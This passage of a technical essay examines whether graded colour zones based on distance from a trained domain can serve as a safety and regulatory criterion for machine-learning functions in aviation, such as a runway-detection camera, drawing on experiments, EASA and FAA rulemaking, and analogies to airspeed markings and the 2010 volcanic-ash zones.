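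False alarms are often not independent, though. Cima and colleagues expect a model's errors to persist from frame to frame where training data is sparse. Similarly, an unusual but harmless field beside the runway could trigger the monitor throughout an approach, and averaging would not remove the alarm.

If false alarms come in bursts of a few seconds, the averaging period has to be longer than the bursts. Requiring half the frames in a ten-second period to be flagged would delay a true alarm by about five seconds, during which an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second travels 350 metres. This delay may be acceptable for slowly worsening haze but not for a lens that suddenly ices over. The developer also has to allow for the pilot's reaction time, because EASA's Objective EXP-19 requires information about unsafe conditions early enough for the pilot to respond.

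Averaging doesn't stop a system from switching back and forth when conditions stay close to a limit. If the true visibility is 1,520 metres and the readings vary by up to 100 metres either way, they will repeatedly cross the camera's limit of 1,500 metres. The usual solution is to set separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering the domain. The system could stop using the model below 1,500 metres and start again only above 1,700. It stops using the model as quickly as before, but if visibility improves by 100 metres a minute, the pilot waits an extra two minutes to get the model back.

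Torens and colleagues ask whether a system should be allowed to resume using the model after an alarm. If it isn't, a single false alarm could disable the function for the rest of the flight.

### Who assures the monitor?

The safety assessment may depend heavily on the monitor. Cima and colleagues analysed failures of the camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft. If the system stops working and alerts the crew, they class the failure as minor. If it gives no alert, the failure is major, or hazardous when another aircraft poses a threat. In a version without a pilot, an unannounced failure during such a threat is catastrophic. They therefore treat the out-of-distribution monitor, like the network and the software that tracks aircraft between frames, as a safety function that needs a high assurance level.

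The industry standard ASTM F3269 instead lets a developer leave a complex function at a lower level of assurance if a well-assured monitor can detect trouble and switch to a well-assured backup. Cima and colleagues object that recognising trouble may be as difficult as the original task, and that the switching can introduce new failures. They argue that if the monitor has to be very complex, the effort would be better spent on the main system. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the function's failures without making them less frequent.

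How serious this objection is depends on the monitor. A check that altitude is between 20 and 50 metres is ordinary software, which existing standards cover. The Mahalanobis distance is also easy to program, but *m* and *S* come from data, which needs the same care as the model's training data. An autoencoder is a second trained model with its own trained domain, and its reconstruction error may be least reliable on the inputs it is supposed to detect.

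The monitor should also not fail for the same reason as the model. In DLR's test, both ran on the same onboard computer, which the team accepted because they were studying performance, not certification. A monitor that reads the network's internal values depends on the network in a similar way. In the runway experiment, heavy image noise made the network wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor that examined its internal values caught only about 6% of those errors. The monitor that checked image properties rejected every noisy image.

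A developer can estimate the monitor's false-alarm rate from ordinary images inside the domain, using the same statistics as for the model's error rate. The monitor's detection rate is harder to establish because it applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar image in the test, and Hodge and colleagues note that results depend heavily on which kinds the developer chooses. Simulation can supply more cases. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a framework under development at DLR that simulates rain, snow, fog and changing daylight to test the edges of an operational design domain. The framework can vary only the conditions that engineers have included in their model of the domain.

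## Does operating further from the trained domain mean greater risk?

Grading a flight by colour is useful only if the colours match the level of risk. The grading assumes that a model makes more errors as its inputs move away from the training data, and that more errors mean more harm. Both assumptions are plausible, but each has important exceptions.

### The case for distance

A generalisation bound does not limit the error rate in conditions missing from the test set. Hodge and colleagues similarly say that once a system has left its ODD, nobody can assume that the safety guarantees still hold.

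This argument shows only that developers know less about a model outside its domain, but there is also experimental evidence that models perform worse there. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly. At brightness factors of two, three and four, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%.

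The runway experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points the same way. The network was wrong on about 20% of the unaltered images. The researchers altered them in five ways, at three strengths each, with these error rates:

| Alteration | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
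| Frosted-glass blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

Every alteration increased the error rate, and stronger versions increased it further. But the size of the increase depended heavily on the kind of alteration. Strong fog caused about as many errors as mild brightening, and strong noise caused nearly three times as many as strong fog. A developer who wants one scale for all five alterations would have to know how much each affects this network.

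### Errors inside the domain

Hodge and colleagues draw a map of the situations a system could meet. The whole map is the world, W. Inside it is the ODD, C, and inside that is M, the part of the ODD that the model represents adequately. M also has gaps, B, where the model fails because of its structure or the way developers trained it. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. The table adds an ordinary sign for comparison and the colour that each region would probably get:

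| Region | Example | Probable colour |
|---|---|---|
| In W but outside C | A Chinese sign | Orange or red |
| In C but outside M | A rare European sign with few training images | Yellow |
| In M but outside B | A common European sign | Green |
| B | A sign that the model failed to learn because of its training settings | Green |

A scheme based on distance can miss the gaps in B. The training data may contain many images of the sign, so a new image of it would be close to them and the system would grade it green. Hodge and colleagues count B as out-of-distribution relative to the model, but a monitor that compares inputs with the training data would not find it. If a car is meant to drive anywhere, C covers all of W, so every failure happens inside the ODD.

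Even the training images carry some risk. Guérin and colleagues' network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images they had trained it on. The distance from each of these images to the nearest training image is zero, so no threshold on that distance could exclude them.

A model can also go wrong on familiar images because the correct answer has changed. If a hard landing shifts the runway camera's mount by one degree and the software still assumes that the camera points straight ahead, the reported position will be about 52 metres off at a range of three kilometres. The images will still look ordinary, because aircraft often approach at a slight angle.

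Guérin and colleagues also tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help. They could simulate one because they knew which set every image came from. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each of these three collections with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets came from other collections, with categories the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images. With two networks, this made 54 combinations.

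In at least half of the 18 combinations with unknown categories, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It typically missed a larger share with altered and adversarial images. It also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

The share of a network's errors that a detector of unfamiliar images catches depends on how common those images are. Suppose the network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. If half of the images are unfamiliar, a perfect detector catches about 94% of the errors. If only 1% are unfamiliar, 10,000 images contain 100 errors on unfamiliar images and about 624 on familiar ones, so the detector catches only about 14%. An aircraft that mostly stays inside its ODD is closer to the second case.

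### Comparing scores with errors

The results for the unaltered runway images allow a direct comparison between leaving the domain and making an error. The researchers' published figures for their three monitors, the first of which checks the limits of the ODD, give these error rates:

| What the monitor checks | Images rejected | Error rate, rejected images | Error rate, accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
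| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 20% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 38% | 18% |

The network was wrong on 22% of the images the first monitor placed outside the ODD and 20% of those it placed inside, although the researchers had trained the network only on images from inside it. About 77% of the network's errors were on images inside the ODD. The check on image properties was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The third monitor did better, but it does not measure distance alone.

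In DLR's drone test, by contrast, the ODD boundary separated good performance from bad, probably because some flights were far outside it. An ODD boundary tracks errors only if developers place it where performance drops.

The altered images show that a model can perform better on images that a monitor rejects more often. The image-property monitor rejected about 95% of images with strong fog, and the network was wrong on 29% of them. The monitor largely missed medium frosted-glass blur, although the network was wrong on 39% of those images. It rejected almost every image with noise, even at the mildest setting, so its rejections did not distinguish mild noise from strong noise, although stronger noise raised the error rate from 32% to 82%. A graded score might make that distinction, but it would probably not help with medium frosted-glass blur, which mostly left the four measured properties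 within their usual ranges.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several detectors, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance, separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones well. But scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily, so an image's score was a poor guide to its kind. If one kind causes far more errors than another, images with the same score can have very different error rates.

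A model's confidence is not a reliable measure of how far an input is from the trained domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) covers 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When the threshold on a standard confidence score was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average.

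Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge monitors by how well they catch a model's errors. The choice of test can change which monitor looks best. Of the six monitors they compared, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, by which a good monitor rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, wherever the input came from. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing error detection and the detection of unfamiliar inputs together, because researchers still tend to evaluate them separately.

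The boundary is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that, with data as complex as images, even ordinary test images almost always lie outside the convex hull of the training data. They discuss classifying a set of images as out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This would define the boundary by the model's errors, but it would apply to sets rather than single images. A developer would need correctly labelled images to draw the boundary, and it would move whenever the developer retrained the model.

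### Two kinds of uncertainty

One reason why distance and error can disagree is that errors have two sources. Suppose *y* is the runway's true position, *f*(*x*) is the best estimate anyone could make from image *x*, and *f̂*(*x*) is the model's estimate. The expected squared error is:

E[(*y* − *f̂*(*x*))²] = *σ*²(*x*) + (*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*))²

The first term, *σ*²(*x*), is the aleatory part, the variation in the true position that the image doesn't capture, for example because of haze or sensor noise. The second term is the model's error, and uncertainty about its size for a new image is the epistemic part. Distance from the training data helps in estimating the second term, because models tend to be less reliable where training examples are few, but it helps very little with the first.

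For example, suppose the company has thousands of hazy images. The haze causes an unavoidable error of about six metres and the model adds an error of one metre, so the typical total error is √(6² + 1²), or about 6.1 metres. On a clear day at an unusual airport, the unavoidable error might be one metre and the model's error three metres, for a total of about 3.2 metres. A scheme based on distance from the trained domain would grade the hazy image as safer, although its expected error is nearly twice as large.

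Under EASA's guidance, learning assurance should already have dealt with epistemic uncertainty. EASA wants developers to reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practical, then assess what remains at the level of the whole system. Zones coloured by distance from the trained domain would therefore mainly track epistemic uncertainty, which should already be small, and largely miss the aleatory uncertainty that EASA expects to remain.

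Measuring epistemic uncertainty directly is not enough either. In *PAGER*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict numbers, as the runway camera does. One of their test functions is *x*², minus 20 when *x* is between 2.25 and 3.01. A gap in the training data covered part of this range. The model's estimated uncertainty was low there, but its predictions were far from the true values. In other cases, a model can extrapolate accurately beyond its training data.

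Their solution combines two scores. They train the model to make each prediction relative to an "anchor", a randomly chosen training example, and repeat the prediction with different anchors. If the answers vary widely, epistemic uncertainty is high. They then reverse the roles: the new input becomes the anchor, and the model has to predict the known answers for training examples. If it does this badly, the new input does not fit the pattern in the training data, which they call non-conformity. The two scores sort inputs into four groups:

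| Uncertainty | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | In-distribution | Low risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

This is a four-step scale like the coloured zones, but it doesn't depend on a single distance. Tests on four simple functions measured the share of samples in the two safest groups whose errors were among the worst fifth. That share was between 7% and 16% for a method that only compared inputs with the training data, between 6% and 27% for one based on uncertainty, and between 0% and 12% for the simpler version of PAGER.

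In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, Dalla Corte (2026) suggests using PAGER in aviation. Most test results would have to fall in the two safest groups. Developers would add protection for the moderate-risk group and exclude high-risk inputs from the ODD.

The group boundaries come from ranking the test samples against one another, so the quarter with the highest uncertainty always counts as high, even if the model is accurate on all of them. Before using such groups in flight, a developer would have to set fixed boundaries and measure the error rate in each group.

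### How often each zone occurs

Even if the error rate does rise from green to red, most errors may still happen in green. The overall error rate is the sum over zones of exposure, *pᵢ* (the share of images in each zone), multiplied by the zone's error rate, *eᵢ*:

*E* = Σ *pᵢeᵢ*

Suppose the runway camera processes 99% of its images in green and 1% in orange, and that the system uses the model's output in both:

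| Zone | Exposure | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
| Orange | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.000149 |

The model is 50 times as likely to make an error on an orange image as on a green one, but about two-thirds of all errors occur in green. In ten million images, there would be about 990 errors in green and 500 in orange. Replacing the model with a perfect backup in orange would therefore remove only about a third of all errors.

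A pilot who has just entered orange cares about the rate of 0.005, which is a good reason to stop using the model. A safety assessment also needs the total, because aviation's acceptable probabilities are per flight hour and depend on how often each condition occurs. A company that worked only on orange would miss the larger source of errors.

The balance can change even if the model doesn't. If an airline moved the camera to routes with more haze, and exposure to orange rose from 1% to 5%, the total error rate would be 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.000345. That is more than double the previous rate, and nearly three-quarters of the errors would occur in orange. The two zones contribute equally when exposure to orange is about 2%.

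### What an error can do

A position error that is harmless far from the runway can be fatal close to it. The approach region in the runway experiment extends from three nautical miles before the runway to 0.08, or about 150 metres. At 70 metres per second, the pilot has about 79 seconds to notice a wrong position at the far end and about two seconds at the near end. The runway is also larger in the image at close range, and the training data may cover such views very well, so an image can be graded green where an error is most dangerous.

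To include this, each zone's contribution needs a third factor, *hᵢ*, the chance that an error leads to an accident:

*R* = Σ *pᵢeᵢhᵢ*

The next table divides the green zone from the last example in two. It assumes that the pilot abandons any approach that is still in orange near the runway. The values of *h* are invented:

| Situation | Exposure | Error rate | Chance of an accident after an error | Share of accidents |
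|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, far from the runway | 0.89 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 8% |
| Green, near the runway | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 88% |
| Orange, far from the runway | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 4% |

Orange has the highest error rate but accounts for the smallest share of accidents. But this result is sensitive to the third factor, the chance that an error causes an accident. If poor visibility made that chance ten times as high in orange, its share of accidents would rise to about 31%.

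The definition of an error also needs to reflect its consequences. In the runway experiment, the network had to draw a box around the runway whose overlap with the correct box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. Missing the runway completely counted the same as drawing a slightly inaccurate box. Dalla Corte instead counts how often an error exceeds a safety threshold, such as a certain number of metres. The permitted share depends on the severity of the failure: less than 10% for minor failures, 5% for major, 3% for hazardous and 1% for catastrophic, each reduced by a margin for generalisation. These limits are far looser than aviation's usual probability limits, and Dalla Corte intends them to be used with monitors, backups and human oversight.

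A supporter of coloured zones could reply that developers should simply weight them by consequence. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe a method that could help. They work at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, and their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit pedestrians. The method has five main steps:

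1. Identify a hazard, such as failing to detect an object.
2. List the events that could lead to it and those that could follow, such as late braking and a collision.
3. Link each event to operating conditions. Fog and low sun affect detection, while snow or gravel on the road affects braking, and speed matters to both.
4. Arrange the events in a fault tree, which shows how they combine to cause an accident, and convert it into a Bayesian network. In this network, each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes.
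5. During operation, enter the measured conditions and calculate how likely the system is to behave correctly.

The network also includes the model's uncertainty, which the system estimates by running the model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. Other inputs describe how complete the training data is and how well developers have tested the model.

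This method can account for dangers that distance from the trained domain does not reflect. Gravel may hardly change how a pedestrian looks to the camera, but it makes the car take longer to stop. An equivalent method for the runway camera could include the distance to the runway, the pilot's workload and whether another landing aid is available. However, the fortiss method produces a level of confidence in the system's behaviour, so developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each kind of accident.

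Finding the probabilities is harder. Experts supply the first values, and developers can refine them with simulations or operational data, but refinement carries its own risks. In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm learned new limits for the car's ODD from simulated drives. If the fog value means visibility in metres, as it does elsewhere in the paper, one rule allows a car to exceed 57 km/h in heavy rain only when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres. That is more likely to be a quirk of the simulations than a sensible safety limit. Causal weighting is therefore most reliable inside the domain, where developers can measure how often the model fails in each condition, and least reliable in the orange and red zones, where they have the least data.

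## Could coloured zones serve as a regulatory criterion?

EU aviation law does not yet have technical rules specific to trained models. EASA's first formal proposal for such rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dates from 10 November 2025 and is still a draft. Coloured zones could therefore be added, but their supporters would have to show that four zones work better than a single boundary.

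### The state of the law

The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers many industries. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, suitable data, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 108 applies them to aviation indirectly by amending the Basic Regulation, the basis of the EU's aviation safety rules (EASA, 2026). The European Commission must now take Section 2 into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. The company with the runway camera would therefore deal mainly with aviation rules, not with the Act itself.

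According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start to apply on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers had postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI, partly because the necessary technical standards were late. The Act has four risk categories, from prohibited to minimal, and a system's category depends on its purpose. A runway camera would stay in the same category for the whole flight, so these categories are not a model for coloured zones.

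EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four tasks. EASA will write a general framework, add means of compliance and guidance, adapt the rules for the areas of aviation named in Article 108, and then do the same for other areas, such as aerodromes. The list of regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend has 17 entries. NPA 2025-07 contains the general framework. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply it to individual areas. That proposal had not yet appeared when Ryan (2026) reported on the work in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September. Public comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them.

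Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA on what organisations would have to do. They would define an operational domain for each AI system and show that their data accurately represents it. In service, they would track measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Models could not learn during operation, and each new version would go through a controlled change process.

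According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on the drone-rules website 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and sets assurance levels from AL2 to AL6 based on risk. It may allow systems of higher criticality than Issue 2 of the concept paper, which excludes levels A and B, but the site doesn't explain how the two scales correspond.

EASA does not mention graded zones in its terms of reference, its summary of the proposal, its 2026 conference paper or its announcement of the proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper. Such short documents could easily omit a technical detail, so they are weak evidence about the full texts. But the duties EASA describes need only one boundary, between the declared domain and everything outside it.

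The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that an AI system may stop giving answers at the limits of its ODD, or invent them without telling the user. A warning zone would address part of this concern. However, the association opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. The association and IFALPA (2025), the international federation of pilots' associations, argued in a joint position paper during the consultation that humans must retain full control. A trained monitor that determined when to replace the runway position would arguably have some of the authority that the pilots want to withhold. A simple altitude check would not raise the same problem.

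EASA could try out zones before the final rules are in place. When existing specifications do not cover a new technology, an authority can write a special condition, a requirement for a particular product or type of product. The UK CAA did this in *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* because the specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover such systems. EASA could also describe zones in an acceptable means of compliance, which would let a developer propose another method. That seems a better place for zones than binding law while the evidence is so limited.

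### Coloured limits on an airspeed indicator

Aviation already uses colours to show how close an aircraft is to its limits. The airspeed indicator of a typical light aeroplane has these markings:

| Marking | Speed range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White arc | From stalling speed in landing configuration to the maximum speed with flaps extended | The pilot may use the flaps |
| Green arc | From stalling speed with flaps up to the maximum structural cruising speed | Normal operation |
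| Yellow arc | From there to the never-exceed speed | Smooth air only |
| Red line | The never-exceed speed | Do not fly faster |

Under the traditional European and US rules for small aeroplanes, the manufacturer derives these speeds from structural calculations and flight tests. The never-exceed speed may be at most 90% of the design dive speed, or of the highest speed shown in flight tests if that is lower. The yellow arc must begin at or below 89% of the never-exceed speed. If both the design dive speed and the highest tested speed are 200 knots, the red line can be no higher than 180 knots, and the yellow arc can start no higher than about 160 knots.

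The boundary between green and yellow also has a physical basis. The structure must withstand a vertical gust of 50 feet per second at the design cruising speed, but only 25 at the dive speed. The yellow arc therefore comes with a precise instruction to stay out of rough air. A yellow zone for a trained model would need an equally specific instruction, such as "use the runway position only if satellite navigation agrees".

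The colours on an airspeed indicator mean the same thing on every light aeroplane, although the speeds they mark differ. A regulator could treat trained models the same way, by fixing what each colour means and letting each developer establish the limits for its own product.

In the example, the test pilot flew 20 knots faster than the red line, the highest speed any owner may fly, and the air pressure on the structure was about 23% higher there. A comparable rule for the camera might require tests in visibility well below the ODD limit of 1,500 metres, to show that performance does not collapse just beyond the limit. But engineers have no general formula for choosing how far below the limit to test, because image recognition does not follow known physical laws as aerodynamic loads do.

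The comparison also has a more basic weakness. Airspeed is a single quantity that the aircraft measures directly and that is clearly related to the loads on its structure, whereas distance from a trained domain combines many quantities, some of them unidentified, and can be a poor guide to error.

### The volcanic ash zones of 2010

Europe's experience with volcanic ash is closer to the problem of trained models, because regulators had to set limits with little evidence. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, the standing guidance was to avoid ash altogether, and authorities closed much of Europe's airspace. Within a week, after consulting engine manufacturers, they allowed flights in concentrations of up to 2 milligrams per cubic metre. In May, the UK authority added a "time-limited zone" between 2 and 4 milligrams, where airlines could fly for a restricted period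 if their aircraft and engine manufacturers agreed. Flights above 4 milligrams remained forbidden.

The intermediate zone reopened airspace that a single limit would have kept closed. Limiting the time aircraft spent there also made sense, because ash can build up inside an engine. Rolls-Royce later based its advice on dose, which is concentration multiplied by time. On that measure, one hour at 4 milligrams per cubic metre equals two hours at 2 milligrams per cubic metre.

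Pilots could not read the ash concentration from an instrument. The zones came from computer forecasts, which depended on uncertain estimates of how much ash the volcano was producing. A sharp line on the map could therefore look far more certain than it was. European authorities later let airlines fly in forecast ash if the national regulator accepted the airline's own safety risk assessment. This gave airlines more flexibility but made the outcome depend more on the quality of each assessment.

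A trained model's zones would have the same weakness whenever the colour came from an estimate, so a rule would need to set a limit on the monitor's error.

### Drawing the boundaries

The developer knows the model best but benefits from a wide green zone. A regulator does not have that incentive, but could hardly set limits for the inner features of every network. The most workable division of work is the one used for airspeed, where the developer proposes the limits and the authority checks them against a common definition.

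No common definition exists yet. Werner and colleagues note that EASA offers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into an ODD for the constituent. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants where the intended domain ends and what the system should not be used for, and that they decide which evidence they can review themselves and which needs independent assessment. For zones, independent assessors could hold a set of test images that the developer has never seen. They would have to replace the set regularly, because developers could gradually learn its contents from repeated test results.

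The evidence a developer has to provide should depend on the zone. In the green and yellow zones, where the system uses the model, the developer has to show that the model works. In the orange zone, the developer mainly has to show that the replacement function and the monitor that triggers it work. In the red zone, the developer has to show that the alert reaches the pilot in time and that the procedure is safe.

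Stefani and colleagues read EASA's guidance as requiring evidence that there are no safety gaps within the ODD. An average over the whole ODD would not provide this. Suppose a company has the 26,500 independent test images needed for an overall margin of one percentage point. If only 2% of them are yellow, it has 530 yellow images, and the margin for that zone is:

√(ln(200) / (2 × 530)) ≈ 0.07

This is seven percentage points, so the company could know the overall error rate quite well and still know little about the yellow zone. A rule would have to set a minimum amount of evidence for each zone in which the system uses the model. Developers would then need to seek out yellow conditions, because ordinary flights would produce too few of them.

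### Stricter limits for more critical systems

EASA wants the effort spent on assurance to match both the safety risk and the reliance placed on the system. When a failure would be more serious, a regulator could keep the definition of distance and require the developer to demonstrate a lower error rate. This would be more direct than demanding a smaller green zone. Many errors happen well inside the domain, so shrinking the zone by distance would not necessarily reduce them.

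The number of test images needed would rise quickly as the permitted error rate fell. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent images without an error, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If only 2% of ordinary images are yellow, the company would have to collect about 1.5 million images to find 30,000 yellow ones. It might reasonably decide to stop using the model in the yellow zone instead.

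The required response could also become stricter. At level D, a yellow runway display might only need a prompt for the pilot to check the position. At level C, the system might have to hide the position unless an independent source confirms it. Under Issue 2, only these two airborne levels need such a distinction.

### Time in each zone

For yellow, a rule could limit the risk that a flight accumulates. If dangerous errors occur at a constant rate *λ* and the permitted risk in yellow is *B* per flight, the longest permitted stay is approximately:

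*t* = *B*/*λ*

With a rate of one in 10,000 per hour and a permitted risk of one in 100,000 per flight, the limit would be a tenth of an hour, or six minutes. The system would need to add up all the time a flight spent in yellow. If it timed each entry separately, a flight that kept crossing the boundary could spend more than six minutes in yellow without reaching the limit.

A model's errors may not build up over time as ash does in an engine. If an unusual field causes an error, the wrong position may appear in the first frame and stay there, so even a ten-second limit would be too long. A time limit could also force a change of display just before landing, when the pilot has least time to deal with it. For most camera systems, it would be better to limit the phases of flight in which the model may operate in yellow, for example by requiring a confirmed position before the aircraft descends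 below a certain height.

In the orange zone, the time limit should depend on the replacement. Satellite navigation might be suitable for the rest of the approach, but an estimate based on the last good camera image could be useless after a few seconds. The red zone needs no time allowance beyond what it takes to complete the safe procedure.

### New versions of the model

Retraining can change the zones even if the written ODD stays the same. Suppose the company adds thousands of low-sun images and shows that it can lower the boundary between yellow and green from 15° to 10°. A flight with the sun at 12° was yellow under the old version but is green under the new one. If an airline updates only half its fleet, two aircraft flying the same approach in that light will be in different zones. The proportion of yellow flights will also fall although the flying has not changed, so safety records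 must include the model's version.

The new model may also be worse in some conditions. For example, extra low-sun images could improve average accuracy but reduce accuracy in haze. The company should therefore repeat the tests in every zone and keep the old model in service until the new one passes. It can keep the same limits on named conditions, such as visibility, if the results support them. It needs to recalibrate thresholds on scores from the network's inner layers whatever the results.

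Zones can also change without retraining, for example when a new camera produces different images. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that if the hardware or software platform running the model changes, EASA's guidance calls for an analysis of which objectives the developer must reassess. A rule on zones could extend that analysis to sensors and include a check that each zone's boundary is still valid.

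### Three objections

**Applicants could make a system look safer by redrawing its ODD.** The camera described earlier fails on 20% of low-sun images and 0.1% of others. If low sun occurs on 10% of the intended approaches, the overall error rate is about 2.1%. If the applicant removes low sun from the ODD, the reported rate drops to 0.1% without any improvement to the camera.

This may be the right decision, since a narrower system can be safer. But someone who saw only the error rate would think the camera had improved. Regulators could require companies to fix the OD before testing and to publish the share of intended operation in each zone beside the error rates. In this case, the company would have to report that the model is unavailable on 10% of approaches. A company could still choose an easy OD at the start, but customers could at least see how much of the intended operation the system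 covers.

**Sharp cut-offs hide gradual change.** A camera does not suddenly become less accurate when visibility falls from 1,501 to 1,499 metres. Cut-offs are still hard to avoid, because the system must either show the position or withhold it. Aviation also uses them for speeds, weather minima and severity classes.

Differences within a zone are more worrying. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% near the clear end of yellow and 2% near the hazy end. If 90% of yellow flights are near the clear end and 10% are near the hazy end, the average is 0.29%. On a hazier route with the proportions reversed, it is 1.81%, about six times as high, though both routes are yellow. Regulators could apply the error limit to the worst part of a zone instead of its average. They could also require the system to record the measurements behind each colour, so that investigators have more than four possible values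 to work with.

**Scores are not comparable across products.** A distance of 10 can be ordinary for one model and extreme for another, so a regulator cannot set a single limit. It could instead define each colour by the performance a developer has demonstrated. Green might mean that the developer has shown, at 95% confidence, that the runway position estimated from the camera's images is off by more than ten metres in fewer than one image in 1,000.

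Basing the colours on the model's performance would allow comparisons between runway cameras, but not between a camera and a system that transcribes radio calls, because their errors have different consequences. Standards groups would have to agree on a definition for each kind of product. The colours would also no longer measure only distance from the trained domain. Haze could be marked yellow, even if it was familiar from training, because the model performs badly in it. This would probably make the scheme more useful to a safety assessor.

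Even with these remedies, zones would not be sufficient on their own. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that no single method is enough at every level of criticality. The review found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and restrictions on a system's architecture each met only some of the certification objectives. Coloured zones are a form of runtime monitoring, so they could add a condition for approval but should not replace the rest of learning assurance.

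### The US approach and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual products instead of a general framework. Under its Issue Paper process, an applicant and the FAA agree on how to show that an unusual design complies with existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe an early case from Collins, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power.

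Collins chose a function at level D because the pilot makes the decision. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved as an Issue Paper. Being only one part of the software did not reduce the assurance required of the network. This process would suit a trial of coloured zones, because the FAA could accept them for one advisory product without committing to a general rule. The disadvantage is that the next applicant might negotiate different zones.

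The FAA has told industry that it is interested in six characteristics of a trained model: precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. It defines intended behaviour as the model's output for inputs inside the ODD, and unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside. By this definition, an accurate runway position is still unintended behaviour if visibility is 1,400 metres and the ODD's minimum is 1,500. The definition allows green and yellow zones inside the ODD, but no zone outside it where the system keeps using the model. This is consistent with the orange zone described earlier, where another function takes over.

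A joint working group of SAE and EUROCAE is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It could eventually serve the purpose that DO-178C and ED-12C serve for conventional software, if the US and European regulators recognise it. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the first release was planned for mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D, because the group had not agreed on guidance for A and B.

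EASA worried that the standard would come too late to support its rulemaking. The FAA thought the draft focused too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. Zones defined by demonstrated error rates could partly address the FAA's criticism, since they are based on how the finished model performs.

If the regulators adopted different zones, a manufacturer might have to test and document the same product twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing US–EU safety agreement, under which each side can accept the other's findings. A joint pilot would be a good way to test whether two authorities would draw the same boundaries from the same evidence.

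### Operational design domains for general AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes using operational design domains (ODDs) for AI in general, including models that work with both text and images. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, though it is sometimes mistaken for a 2026 proposal because it reappeared online that June.

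Khlaaf argues that most audits examine a model's general properties without specifying where people will use it. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for assessors to cover all its risks. An operational design domain (ODD) would narrow the task to a particular application and its operating conditions. Assessors could then identify hazards, estimate their severity and likelihood, and look for ways the system could leave its permitted conditions.

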